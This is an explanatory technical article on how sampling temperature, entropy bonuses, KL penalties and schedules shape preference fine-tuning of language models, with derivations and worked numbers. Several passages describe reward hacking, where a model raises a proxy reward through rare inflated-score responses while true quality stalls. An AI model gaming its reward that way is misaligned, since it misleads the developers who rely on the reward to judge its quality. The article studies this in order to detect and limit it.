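# Sampling Temperature, Entropy Bonuses and Exploration Schedules in Preference Fine-Tuning

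## How preference fine-tuning works and where sampling settings enter

Preference fine-tuning trains a language model to give responses that people prefer. It comes after pretraining, where the model learns to predict text, and usually after a round of training on example answers. Its best-known form, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), became widely known with ChatGPT in 2022. In most versions, the model writes responses, a scoring system rates them, and training makes the highly rated ones more likely. Because the model learns from its own responses, any setting that changes what it writes also changes what it can learn. Developers control the randomness of these responses mainly through the sampling temperature, entropy bonuses that reward the model for staying unpredictable, and schedules that change either of these over time.

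### From comparisons to a training objective

*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma et al., 2023) describes the usual pipeline in three phases. Developers first fine-tune a pretrained model on good example responses. In the second phase, the fine-tuned model writes pairs of responses to many prompts, human labellers mark the response they prefer, and developers fit a reward model to those choices. In the third phase, developers use reinforcement learning to train the language model against the reward model. OpenAI's InstructGPT, which set the pattern, used about 33,000 prompts for the second phase and 31,000 for the third, according to Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026). Sampling already matters in the second phase, because labellers can't choose between two identical responses.

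The usual link between choices and scores is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons. It supposes that each response $y$ to a prompt $x$ has a hidden score $r(x,y)$, and that the chance of a labeller preferring $y_1$ to $y_2$, written $P(y_1 \succ y_2)$, follows from the lead $d$ of the first score over the second:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2) = \sigma(d) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-d}}.$$

A lead of one point gives a 73% chance of winning, and a lead of two points gives 88%. Only the difference counts, so adding the same constant to every score changes nothing. The reward model is typically a language model with a small extra layer that outputs a single number for a whole response. Training adjusts it until the formula gives high probability to the choices the labellers actually made. It remains a proxy, fitted to a limited set of comparisons, and its scores can be badly wrong on text unlike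 anything in that set.

Reinforcement learning then looks for the model $\pi$ that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big).$$

The first term is the expected reward. The second is a penalty for moving away from the reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, normally the supervised model from the first phase. The penalty uses KL divergence, which measures how far apart two distributions are. To estimate it, a trainer samples responses from the new model and averages the logarithm of the ratio between each response's probability under the new model and its probability under the reference. The divergence is zero when the two models behave identically and grows when the new model often writes things the reference model would rarely write. The KL coefficient $\beta$ sets how heavily the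 divergence is penalized. According to Rafailov and colleagues, the penalty keeps the model near text on which the reward model is accurate and stops the responses from narrowing to a single high-reward answer. Reward hacking and loss of diversity therefore both depend on $\beta$, even if the sampling temperature is never changed.

Sampling enters the formula through the subscript $y \sim \pi$, which means that responses come from the model's unmodified distribution, at a temperature of 1 and with no tokens excluded. With any other sampling setting, the responses come from a different distribution than the one in the objective.

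### The algorithms, and which of them generate text

Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) was the standard algorithm for the third phase in early RLHF. The model generates a batch of responses (rollouts), and the reward model scores them. Another network, the value model, estimates the reward to expect from each token onward. The difference between the outcome and this estimate is the token's advantage. PPO makes tokens with positive advantage more likely and tokens with negative advantage less likely, commonly taking one to four gradient steps on a batch before generating a new one. After the first step, the model no longer matches the one that generated the batch, so PPO weights each token by the ratio of its new probability to its old one and stops rewarding changes once the ratio leaves a narrow band. With a band of 0.8 to 1.2, PPO stops pushing up the probability of a token with positive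 advantage once that batch has made it 20% more likely. PPO takes a lot of memory and computation. Wang, Ramnath and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training*, count four models in memory at once (policy, reference, reward and value), in addition to the constant generation of new text.

Two simpler related methods drop the value model and compare several responses to the same prompt instead. REINFORCE Leave-One-Out (RLOO) takes the reward of each response and subtracts the average reward of the others. Group Relative Policy Optimisation (GRPO) subtracts the average of the whole group and divides by the group's standard deviation. If four responses earn rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 0, RLOO gives the first an advantage of 1 and the rest −0.33 each, while GRPO gives 1.73 and −0.58. If all four earn the same reward, the reward provides no learning signal for that prompt under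 either rule. Both methods are therefore directly sensitive to the training temperature. Lambert suggests a GRPO exercise in which readers vary it on a task with checkable answers, and warns that a very low temperature can make the samples nearly identical, while a very high one can produce too many malformed answers. PPO, RLOO and GRPO all generate text throughout training. All three are derived as on-policy methods, although large training systems usually let generation and updates run slightly out of step to save time.

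Direct preference optimisation (DPO) removes both the separate reward model and the generation loop. The objective above has an exact solution, which makes it possible to write the reward in terms of the trained model's own probabilities and to fit those to the labellers' choices directly. Let $s(y) = \ln \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \ln \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)$ be the amount by which training has raised the log-probability of a response $y$ above its value in the reference model. For a preferred response $y_w$ and a rejected one $y_l$ the loss is

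$$-\ln \sigma\big(\beta\,[\,s(y_w) - s(y_l)\,]\big).$$

The DPO loss falls when the trained model $\pi_\theta$ has raised the preferred response, relative to the reference model, by more than it has raised the rejected one. The loss has no explicit KL term; *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) explains that the reference model imposes the constraint implicitly. DPO generates no text during training, but someone sampled the pairs beforehand at some temperature. A developer who downloads a public preference dataset inherits that choice, often along with pairs that a different model wrote. When the model behind a dataset is unavailable, Rafailov and colleagues first train a stand-in reference model on the preferred responses, to narrow the gap between the reference model and the model that wrote the data.

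Training on a fixed set of pairs has another weakness. DPO widens the gap between preferred and rejected responses, often by making both less likely, the rejected one more so. Lambert describes work suggesting that the lost probability goes to responses outside the training data, where no comparison exists to correct the model. Iterative DPO addresses this by training in rounds. In each round, the current model writes new responses, a reward model or another judge ranks them, and DPO trains the model on the resulting pairs. Online DPO shortens the rounds until the model learns from pairs it has just produced. Wang and colleagues therefore class iterative DPO as on-policy and ordinary DPO as offline. Each round requires choosing sampling settings again, as well as how many responses to draw per prompt and which of them to pair.

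Rejection sampling, the simplest method, also generates its own data. The model writes perhaps 10 to 30 responses to each prompt, the reward model picks the best, and developers train the model on those as example answers. Lambert lists 0.7 to 1.0 as common training temperatures for this method. If the temperature is too low, the reward model has to choose among nearly identical responses.

### Temperature, truncation and entropy

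A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. For every possible next token $i$ it computes a score $z_i$, the logit, and the softmax function turns these scores into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}.$$

The temperature $T$ divides every logit first. Suppose only three tokens, A, B and C, are possible, with logits 2, 1 and 0.

| Temperature | A | B | C | Entropy (nats) |
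|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.87 | 0.12 | 0.02 | 0.44 |
| 1.0 | 0.67 | 0.24 | 0.09 | 0.83 |
| 1.5 | 0.56 | 0.29 | 0.15 | 0.97 |

Entropy, $-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i$, measures how spread out the probabilities are. It is zero when one token has all the probability and highest when all three tokens are equally likely, where it equals $\ln 3 \approx 1.10$. Temperature never changes the ranking of the tokens. As $T$ approaches zero, the probability that the model picks A approaches 1.

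Small differences at one token compound over a response. If a model faced this same choice 20 times, it would pick A every time in about 1 response in 17 at $T = 0.5$, 1 in 3,500 at $T = 1$ and 1 in 100,000 at $T = 1.5$. The effect is less extreme in real text, which has many near-certain tokens and a few open choices. Still, it explains why a modest change in temperature can determine whether a group of rollouts contains any contrast.

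The word "temperature" covers several settings. The training temperature is the $T$ at which the model generates the responses it then trains on. The loss temperature is the $T$ at which the trainer recomputes the log-probabilities of those responses to calculate the update. These two can differ. With a training temperature of 0.5 and a loss temperature of 1, for example, token B is twice as likely in the loss as it was in the sampler. The evaluation temperature is the $T$ at which someone tests or uses the finished model, and it does not change the weights. Some papers also call the KL coefficient $\beta$ a temperature, although it is not a sampling setting, because it divides the reward in the solution of the training objective much as $T$ divides the logits.

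The table shows why these need separate names. Suppose the reference model produces the middle row, and training changes the weights until the model produces the top row when sampled at a temperature of 1. On this token, the new model has a KL divergence of 0.12 nats from the reference, which adds a penalty of 0.012 units of reward when $\beta$ is 0.1. Sampling the reference model at a temperature of 0.5 gives exactly the same probabilities without changing the weights. A loss of diversity in the output may therefore come from training or from the evaluation temperature, and readers can't tell which if a study gives its results at a single unstated temperature.

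Truncation removes unlikely tokens before one is sampled. Top-k sampling keeps the $k$ most likely tokens and rescales their probabilities to sum to one. At $T = 1$ and $k = 2$, token C is removed and the probabilities of A and B rise to 0.73 and 0.27. Top-p sampling keeps the smallest set of most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least $p$, so the number of tokens kept depends on how spread out the distribution is. If temperature is applied first and $p = 0.9$, C is removed at $T = 1$ but kept at $T = 1.5$. Two runs with the same temperature but different truncation can therefore explore quite different text.

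An entropy bonus acts on the model's weights rather than on how responses are sampled. The trainer adds $\alpha$ times the model's entropy to the reward, or subtracts it from the loss, so that updates favour less certain predictions. With $\alpha = 0.01$, the bonus for the middle row of the table is 0.008. The bonus is meant to prevent entropy collapse, after which sampled responses are too alike for methods like GRPO to compare usefully. However, it rewards spreading probability to any token, sensible or not, whereas the KL penalty favours only the kinds of variety that the reference model already had.

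A schedule changes one of these settings by rule. It may lower the training temperature from 1.2 to 0.8 over a run (annealing), use a higher temperature for the first tokens of each response than for the rest, or shrink $\alpha$ as training proceeds. Some rules depend on measurements taken during training. According to Lambert, early PPO implementations adjusted the KL penalty to hold the model at a target distance from the reference, while most current RLHF code keeps the penalty constant.

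### Measuring diversity, reward hacking and calibration

Diversity is variety among the responses a model gives to one prompt. For short answers, the simplest measure is the number of distinct answers among, say, ten samples. For longer text, researchers often convert each response into a vector that represents its meaning, then average the distances between the vectors to get the semantic spread. In mathematics and code, a common measure is pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ sampled answers is correct. For example, a model that always solves the first of two problems and never the second scores 0.50 at both pass@1 and pass@10, while a model that solves each problem in 30% of attempts scores 0.30 at pass@1 but 0.97 at pass@10. Pass@k therefore reflects useful variety, but it also reflects skill, so a rise in pass@k alone does not prove that the responses have become more diverse.

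Reward hacking occurs when the measured reward rises but the quality it is meant to measure stalls or falls. Detecting it takes two scores: the proxy reward that training maximises, and a rating from an independent judge, which may be a panel of people, another AI model or a second reward model. Researchers plot both scores against training time or KL divergence from the reference model and look for the point where they diverge. Lambert reproduces an example from Anthropic's 2022 work on a helpful and harmless assistant, in which the researchers split their preference data in half and trained one reward model on each half. They optimised the assistant against the first reward model and tracked its score on the second. After about 150,000 training samples, gains on the first stopped carrying over to the second. The comparison probably understates reward hacking, because two reward models fitted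 to the same labellers' choices can share a weakness, such as a liking for long answers, that raises both scores together.

Calibration is how closely a model's confidence in its answers matches how often they are right. The usual measure, expected calibration error, sorts answers into bins by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its share of the answers. Suppose a model answers 100 questions. On 60 it is 90% confident and gets 45 right, so its accuracy is 75% and the gap is 0.15. On the other 40 it is 60% confident and gets 26 right, so its accuracy is 65% and the gap is 0.05. The error is $0.6 \times 0.15 + 0.4 \times 0.05 = 0.11$. A model can have a low error even if its confidence is uninformative. If this one gave 71% confidence on every question and got the same 71 right, its error would be zero.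 Confidence can mean the probability of the answer's tokens, the share of repeated samples that agree, or a percentage the model writes out. Rescaling the logits changes token probabilities, and changing the evaluation temperature changes how often samples agree, so calibration figures, like diversity figures, should be reported with the temperature used.

### The kinds of evidence

Some of the evidence on these settings comes from mathematical derivations of what an objective or a sampler should do under stated assumptions. Other evidence comes from controlled experiments that vary one setting and hold the rest of a training run fixed. Developers' technical reports cover much larger models, but they describe one recipe that worked, so they rarely isolate the effect of a single setting.

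Many recent experiments use verifiable rewards. In place of a reward model, a program checks whether the final answer is right or the code passes its tests, and typically returns 1 or 0. These experiments are easy to score and compare, and they use the same algorithms as preference training, so their findings about entropy and rollouts may well carry over. But checkers leave much less room for reward hacking than a learned reward model does, which Lambert notes is part of the reason many developers of reasoning models have dropped the KL penalty. A higher training temperature that helps a model find more correct proofs is therefore not necessarily safe with a reward model, because wider exploration may also turn up more of the strange responses that the reward model overrates. The two kinds of task also differ in how much the final answers should vary. Ten ways of adding up the primes below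 20 should all end at 77, but someone who asks for ten poems about a goldfish wants ten different poems.

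## Theory: what the training objective rewards

DPO relies on an exact solution to the training objective. For any reward, reference model and KL coefficient, this solution gives the probability that a perfectly trained model would assign to each response. It shows how much training should narrow a model's output and which terms of the objective can widen it again. The results below concern learned preferences, except where the text mentions verifiable rewards.

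### The optimum of the KL-penalised objective

Take a single prompt and leave $x$ out of the notation. The objective is then

$$J(\pi) = \sum_y \pi(y)\Big[r(y) - \beta \ln \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}\Big].$$

Now build a new distribution by multiplying each reference probability by $e^{r(y)/\beta}$ and rescaling so that the total is one:

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}, \qquad Z = \sum_y \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}.$$

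Solving this for the reward gives $r(y) = \beta \ln\big(\pi^*(y)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\big) + \beta \ln Z$. Substituting it into the objective cancels $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ and leaves

$$J(\pi) = \beta \ln Z - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*).$$

The first term does not depend on $\pi$. The divergence is never negative and is zero only when $\pi = \pi^*$, so $\pi^*$ is the unique optimum. The result is older than language model training, and *EMA Policy Gradient* (2026) credits it to papers from 2010 onward. *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (Tomihari and Sato, 2026) uses the same rewriting when the reward is the model's own log-probability. The optimum is then the reference distribution raised to the power $1 + 1/\beta$, so the model becomes more certain without any information about preferences.

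The ratio between two responses is easier to read than the full formula:

$$\frac{\pi^*(y_1)}{\pi^*(y_2)} = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_1)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_2)} \; e^{(r(y_1) - r(y_2))/\beta}.$$

Two responses with equal rewards keep the probability ratio they had in the reference model. At $\beta = 0.1$, a one-point difference in reward multiplies that ratio by $e^{10}$, or about 22,000, in favor of the higher-reward response.

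This solution does not depend on the training temperature. With unlimited data, perfect optimisation and updates that correctly account for how the responses were sampled, runs at training temperatures of 0.7 and 1.2 would end with the same model. The training temperature can therefore have a lasting effect only when at least one of these conditions fails. Data are finite, so a response that the sampler rarely produces gets little feedback. Optimisation is imperfect, and developers usually stop a run well before it converges. The training temperature can also differ from the loss temperature.

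### Small majorities become near-certainties

Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, work out what the optimum does when raters disagree. Suppose a share $p$ of raters prefers $y$ to $y'$. A reward model that fits their choices perfectly gives $y$ a lead of $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$ points, since that is the lead at which the Bradley-Terry formula returns $p$. Putting this lead into the ratio above gives

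$$\frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi^*(y')} = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y')} \left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^{1/\beta}.$$

Training thus raises the raters' odds to the power $1/\beta$. If 80% of raters prefer $y$, their odds are 4 to 1. With $\beta = 0.1$ and a reference model that assigns both responses equal probability, the trained model's odds are $4^{10}$, or about a million to 1. Slocum and colleagues put typical values of $\beta$ between 0.01 and 0.1. At 0.01, the odds are $4^{100}$, or about $1.6 \times 10^{60}$ to 1.

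The KL penalty has so little effect here because the penalty for giving up one of two options is small compared with the reward gained. Moving from an even split to always writing $y$ raises the average reward by 0.69 points. It also adds 0.69 nats of divergence, but at $\beta = 0.1$ the penalty for that is only 0.07 points.

The objective also amplifies milder preferences. Slocum and colleagues imagine a hard geometry problem for which 60% of the preferred solutions use synthetic methods and 40% use coordinates. At $\beta = 0.1$, the optimum would use coordinates in fewer than 2% of its attempts, even if only coordinates work. They extend the result to more than two options with a survey in which four policies for reducing inequality get 55%, 20%, 15% and 10% support. If the reference model gives all four equal probability, the formula gives the first policy 99.996%. Slocum and colleagues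 also expect poor calibration, because such a model would put high probability on one answer to nearly every multiple-choice question, whether or not that answer was right.

The KL penalty, which some papers describe as a safeguard against this kind of collapse, can still permit it. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that the optimum gives some probability to every response that the reference model could write, but this result holds even if that probability is one in a million. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026), which studies verifiable rewards, gives a more informative bound. If the reference model uses the best strategy 10% of the time, and that strategy leads every other by at least one reward point, the optimum at $\beta = 0.1$ uses it at least 99.96% of the time.

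The amplification also depends on the direction of the divergence. The standard penalty averages over responses from the trained model. *EMA Policy Gradient* derives a different optimum for a penalty that averages over responses from the reference model. In the 80/20 example with $\beta = 0.1$, that optimum gives odds of about 28 to one.

Sharpening can also be useful. In HH-RLHF, a public dataset of preferences about helpful and harmless replies, raters disagree 37% of the time, and Slocum and colleagues note that much of this is probably noise. If raters would all agree after careful thought, amplifying the majority removes errors. But the formula does not distinguish careless clicks from real differences of opinion. The exponent is also correct only if the reward model keeps the scale of the Bradley-Terry fit. Halving all rewards before training gives the same optimum as doubling $\beta$,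 so values of $\beta$ from two projects are comparable only if their rewards have the same scale.

### Separating entropy from closeness to the reference

The KL penalty combines two quantities:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = -H(\pi) + H(\pi, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}).$$

Here $H(\pi)$ is the entropy of the trained model over whole responses. The cross-entropy $H(\pi, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = -\sum_y \pi(y) \ln \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)$ is high when the trained model writes things that the reference model finds unlikely. The ordinary objective gives both the same weight, $\beta$. Slocum and colleagues separate them in a method called soft preference learning, which maximises

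$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[r(y)] + \alpha H(\pi) - \beta H(\pi, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}).$$

The new optimum needs no new derivation. The objective is the average of $r(y) + \beta \ln \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y) - \alpha \ln \pi(y)$. That is an entropy-regularised problem with $r(y) + \beta \ln \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)$ in place of the reward, and its solution is

$$\pi^*(y) \propto \exp\!\left(\frac{r(y) + \beta \ln \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}{\alpha}\right) = \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)^{\beta/\alpha}\, e^{r(y)/\alpha}.$$

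The raters' odds are now raised to the power $1/\alpha$, and the reference model's odds to the power $\beta/\alpha$. The table gives the trained model's odds in favour of the response that 80% of raters prefer, first for a uniform reference model and then for one that favours the other response by 9 to 1.

| $\alpha$ | $\beta$ | Odds, uniform reference | Odds, reference 9 to 1 against |
|---|---|---|---|
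| 0.1 | 0.1 | 1,048,576 | 116,508 |
| 0.2 | 0.1 | 1,024 | 341 |
| 1 | 0.1 | 4 | 3.2 |
| 1 | 1 | 4 | 0.44 |

Doubling the entropy weight cuts the odds from about a million to about a thousand. With $\alpha = 1$ and a uniform reference, the model reproduces the raters' 4-to-1 odds. Ordinary training with $\beta = 1$ gives the raters' preference the same weight, but it also keeps the reference model's preferences at full strength, so the response that most raters dislike remains more likely (last row).

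Weakening the reference model's influence can make garbled text more likely. Such text is normally rare because the reference model gives it tiny probabilities. At $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.1$, a response that is a billion times less likely than another under the reference model becomes only about eight times less likely before the reward is applied, which removes most of that protection. In experiments covered later with other work on diversity, Slocum and colleagues got the best results between the two extremes.

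Ordinary entropy bonuses are much smaller than these weights. If a developer keeps the KL penalty at 0.1 and adds a bonus of 0.01 on the entropy of whole responses, the total entropy weight is 0.11, and the odds in the example fall from about a million to one to about 300,000 to one. A bonus of this size barely affects diversity at the optimum, though it may still matter during training.

### Whole responses and single tokens

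The solution with separate weights is the ordinary optimum raised to the power $\beta/\alpha$ and rescaled, so the ratio $\alpha/\beta$ acts like a temperature on whole responses. It is equivalent to ordinary sampling temperature only when answers are one token long. In that case, sampling the million-to-one model at an evaluation temperature of 10 would restore odds of 4 to one.

*Sharpen Without Search* (2026) illustrates the difference with a vocabulary of two tokens, a and b, and answers two tokens long. The first token is a with probability 0.6. After a, the second token is a again with probability 0.9, while after b both tokens are equally likely. A temperature of 0.5 squares the probabilities at each step and rescales them, so 30.8% of answers start with b. Squaring the probabilities of the four complete answers and rescaling once gives 21.3% instead. Each answer that starts with b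 has a probability of only 0.2, but token temperature rescales the first step using only 0.6 and 0.4, regardless of what comes next.

The gap comes from the rescaling. *Depth-Entropy Guided Sampling for Training-Free LLM Reasoning* (2026) proves that the two methods agree only if the product of the rescaling factors along a response is the same for every response. Tomihari and Sato measure the disagreement. Let $k$ be the power, so that token temperature is $1/k$. For two possible next tokens $a$ and $b$,

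$$\frac{\text{odds of } a \text{ over } b \text{, scaling whole responses}}{\text{odds of } a \text{ over } b \text{, scaling tokens}} = e^{(1-k)\,(H_k(a) - H_k(b))},$$

where $H_k(a) = \frac{1}{1-k} \ln \sum_z q_a(z)^k$ is the Rényi entropy, a relative of ordinary entropy, of the continuations $z$ that can follow $a$. In the example $k = 2$, and the Rényi entropies are 0.20 after a and 0.69 after b. The correction is $e^{0.49} = 1.64$, which turns odds of 2.25 into 3.69. The same algebra holds for $k$ below 1, which corresponds to raising the temperature. In that case, scaling whole responses gives more weight than token temperature does to openings that leave many continuations available.

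Applying a low temperature to each token can give a very different distribution from applying it to whole responses. Suppose A starts 60% of responses and has ten equally likely continuations, while B starts 40% and has only one. The single response starting with B has a probability of 40%, and each response starting with A has a probability of 6%. A token temperature of 0.1 makes the model start with A 98% of the time, but applying the same temperature to the probabilities of whole responses makes it start with B almost every time. *Reasoning with Sampling* (Karan and Du, 2025) explains that scaling whole responses generally favours tokens with a few very likely continuations, while low token temperature favours tokens with many unlikely ones. A separate paper, *Reasoning with Sampling: Cutting at Decision Points* (2026), proves that the two distributions can be almost disjoint even for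 sequences of two tokens.

Token temperature does not reliably control entropy. For a single choice, a higher temperature always raises entropy unless all options are equally likely. *The Well-Tempered Classifier* (Mattei and Loureiro, 2026) proves this and then gives a sequence model in which a higher token temperature does not always raise entropy. The model writes two tokens, each 0 or 1. The first is 1 with probability 0.51. The second is 1 with probability 0.51 if the first is 1, and with probability 0.01 if the first is 0.

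| Temperature | Chance that the first token is 1 | Entropy of the pair (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.60 | 1.077 |
| 0.57 | 0.52 | 1.052 |
| 1.0 | 0.51 | 1.074 |

Raising the temperature from 0.1 to 0.57 makes the first token slightly less predictable, but it also moves probability from the branch where the second token is open to the branch where it is nearly fixed. The second effect is larger, so entropy over the whole response falls slightly. The example was constructed to show this, and Mattei and Loureiro leave open how much it matters in real language models. Still, a developer can't assume that raising the training temperature has the same effect as raising $\alpha$, or that it will increase entropy over whole responses.

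### Maximum-entropy training and SimPO

Setting the cross-entropy weight to zero removes the reference model altogether. What remains is the maximum-entropy objective, long familiar in reinforcement learning:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[r(y)] + \alpha H(\pi), \qquad \text{with optimum} \quad \pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\, e^{r(y)/\alpha}.$$

Çağatan and Akgün (2025), in *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF*, show that this objective leads to SimPO (simple preference optimisation), a popular relative of DPO that uses no reference model. They follow the same steps that produce DPO. Solving the optimum for the reward gives $r(y) = \alpha \ln \pi^*(y) + \alpha \ln Z$. The Bradley-Terry formula uses only the difference between two rewards, so $\ln Z$ cancels and

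$$P(y_w \succ y_l) = \sigma\big(\alpha \ln \pi^*(y_w) - \alpha \ln \pi^*(y_l)\big).$$

Fitting this formula to the labellers' choices gives a loss with no reference model in it. The loss that SimPO actually uses has two more parts:

$$-\ln \sigma\!\left(\frac{\alpha}{|y_w|} \ln \pi_\theta(y_w) - \frac{\alpha}{|y_l|} \ln \pi_\theta(y_l) - \gamma\right).$$

SimPO divides each log-probability by the response's length in tokens, $|y|$, and requires the preferred response to win by a margin $\gamma$. Çağatan and Akgün stress that neither part follows from the maximum-entropy objective. Length normalisation is a practical fix that keeps length from dominating the comparison. Without it, if each token has a log-probability of about −1, a response of 50 tokens scores −50 and one of 100 tokens scores −100. In DPO, the reference model's log-probabilities offset most of this difference. But dividing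 by length breaks the maximum-entropy derivation, because $\ln Z$ no longer cancels unless the two responses are equally long. The margin is a fixed replacement for the difference between the reference model's log-probabilities for the two responses, which varies from pair to pair in DPO.

Without a reference model, the reward alone has to suppress nonsense. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about $10^{47}$ possible strings of ten tokens. Suppose a billion of them are good answers. For the optimal policy to produce a good answer even half the time at $\alpha = 0.1$, good answers must outscore the rest by almost nine points, and the required lead grows roughly in proportion to length. Training a reward model on fluent responses does not ensure that it scores gibberish that accurately.

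The KL penalty also pulls a drifting model back towards the reference, but the entropy term does not. SimPO trains on a fixed set of written responses, which limits the damage from drift. In experiments described later, Çağatan and Akgün often saw reward hacking when they used the maximum-entropy objective to train models on the models' own output.

### H-DPO: the same split, used to sharpen

Omura, Fujita and Kataoka (2025), in *Entropy Controllable Direct Preference Optimization*, separate entropy from cross-entropy in the same way but want less entropy. Their method, H-DPO, multiplies the entropy weight by a factor usually below 1. In code, this changes only the coefficient on the trained model's log-probabilities in the DPO loss. With a factor of 0.8 and $\beta = 0.1$, the entropy weight is 0.08, and the odds in the 80/20 example become about 34 million to one.

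Omura and colleagues begin their argument by fitting a single bell curve to a distribution with two humps, minimising the KL divergence. One curve cannot match both humps, and the best fit can be a wide curve across them, with much of its probability in the valley between. For a language model, the valley would be text to which the reference model assigns low probability. Giving entropy less weight makes the curve fit just one hump. They also point out that people often evaluate trained models at temperatures below 1, which sharpens the output distribution with no guarantee that the model is still optimal for the training objective. H-DPO includes this sharpening in the objective.

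The two proposals are compatible because they suit different tasks. Sharpening helps on questions with one correct answer but hurts on questions where people disagree, so a single entropy weight for a whole training run is necessarily a compromise. The later section on diversity covers H-DPO's experimental results.

### When a small KL divergence does not protect quality

In practice, the measured reward is true quality, meaning what raters actually want, plus an error that the discussion so far has left out. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) finds that whether a KL penalty controls this error depends on how common very large errors are.

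A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of a value above $t$ shrinks more slowly than any exponential as $t$ grows. In "Catastrophic Goodhart", Kwa and colleagues prove that if the rewards of the reference model's responses are heavy-tailed, a model can have an arbitrarily high average reward with a KL divergence from the reference arbitrarily close to zero. If true quality is light-tailed and only the errors in the reward are heavy-tailed, such a model may be no better than the reference. The title refers to Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

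The proof constructs a model that almost always behaves normally but occasionally writes a response with an enormous error. Suppose the chance of an error above $t$ is $1/t^3$. Raising the chance of an error above 1,000 from one in a billion to 1% adds at least 10 points to the average reward and about 0.15 nats of KL divergence. Raising the chance of an error above a million to one in 100,000 adds at least as much reward but only about 0.0003 nats. With a light tail such as $e^{-t}$, both changes add about 10 nats, so using larger, rarer errors doesn't reduce the divergence.

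The formula for the optimum also fails when the reward is heavy-tailed, because the sum $Z$, which averages $e^{r/\beta}$ over the reference model's responses, is then infinite at every value of $\beta$. In that case no best model exists, however strong the penalty.

Kwa and colleagues did not find this problem in the two open reward models they tested, which have 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters. Most of the scores looked light-tailed. They also searched for token sequences with unusually high rewards. Producing the best one 1% of the time would add more than 13 nats of KL divergence and raise the average reward by only about 0.02. Rewards on strings of limited length always have a maximum, so the theorem can apply only approximately. A developer can rule out the problem by capping the reward.

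Light-tailed errors are not enough for safety either. If the errors are also independent of quality, and quality has no upper limit, then weakening the KL penalty makes true quality grow without bound. Kwa and colleagues doubt that independence holds in practice, and they give a simple example in which dependence eliminates the gain in quality. The reward is exact for very good and very bad responses, and noisy but right on average for mediocre ones. The highest scores then go to mediocre responses whose scores are inflated by noise, so selecting for ever higher scores brings true quality back to the average. They suspect that some form of dependence explains why earlier experiments found reward hacking even though reward models look light-tailed.

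### Why training may miss the optimum

These formulas describe the optimum of the training objective, which a real run may not reach. A response that the reference model writes once in a billion attempts can dominate that optimum, but training with eight rollouts per prompt will almost certainly never sample it. This gives some protection against rare errors in the reward, though wider exploration weakens that protection.

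The model may also be unable to represent the optimum. With a verifiable reward of 1 or 0, the ideal solution at small $\beta$ is the reference model with wrong answers removed, which keeps all the variety among correct ones. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that training can collapse onto a few correct answers when no available setting of the weights achieves this solution. Suppose training can reach only two models. One is right 95% of the time, gives varied answers and has a KL divergence of 0.5 nats from the reference. The other is right 99% of the time, repeats a single answer and has a divergence of 3 nats. At $\beta = 0.1$, the varied model scores 0.90 on the objective and the repetitive one 0.69. At $\beta = 0.01$, the repetitive model scores higher, with 0.96 against 0.945.

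Variety lost during training can also be hard to recover. A response whose probability has fallen to one in a thousand appears in fewer than 1% of groups of eight rollouts, so the reward can rarely raise that probability again, even if the optimal policy would make it one half.

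## Theory: how the choice of samples changes what is learned

A training run learns mostly about the responses it samples. The sampler therefore determines how many comparisons a run needs before it finds a good but rare response. Sampling at a temperature that differs from the loss temperature can also bias the updates. The results below on bonuses and samplers concern learned preferences, except for one test on mathematics. The work on falling entropy uses verifiable rewards.

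### Coverage

*Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (Kim, Bai and colleagues, 2025) shows that the DPO loss barely constrains a model outside its data. For any pair of responses, the loss depends only on the ratio of their probabilities. A model that gives them 60% and 30% therefore has the same loss as one that gives them 6% and 3% and puts the other 91% on text that nobody compared.

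Kim and colleagues also derive the size of one gradient step. If training could adjust each response separately, the change in a response's implied reward, $\beta \ln(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$, would be proportional to how often the response appears in the data, multiplied by the gap between its true win rate and the win rate the model implies. The implied reward of a response that never appears would not change. Real networks share weights between responses, so training on one response affects others. When Kim and colleagues trained on a single pair, a response similar in meaning to the preferred one also became more likely. This spillover can also do harm, and when they trained on many pairs, some preferred responses became less likely.

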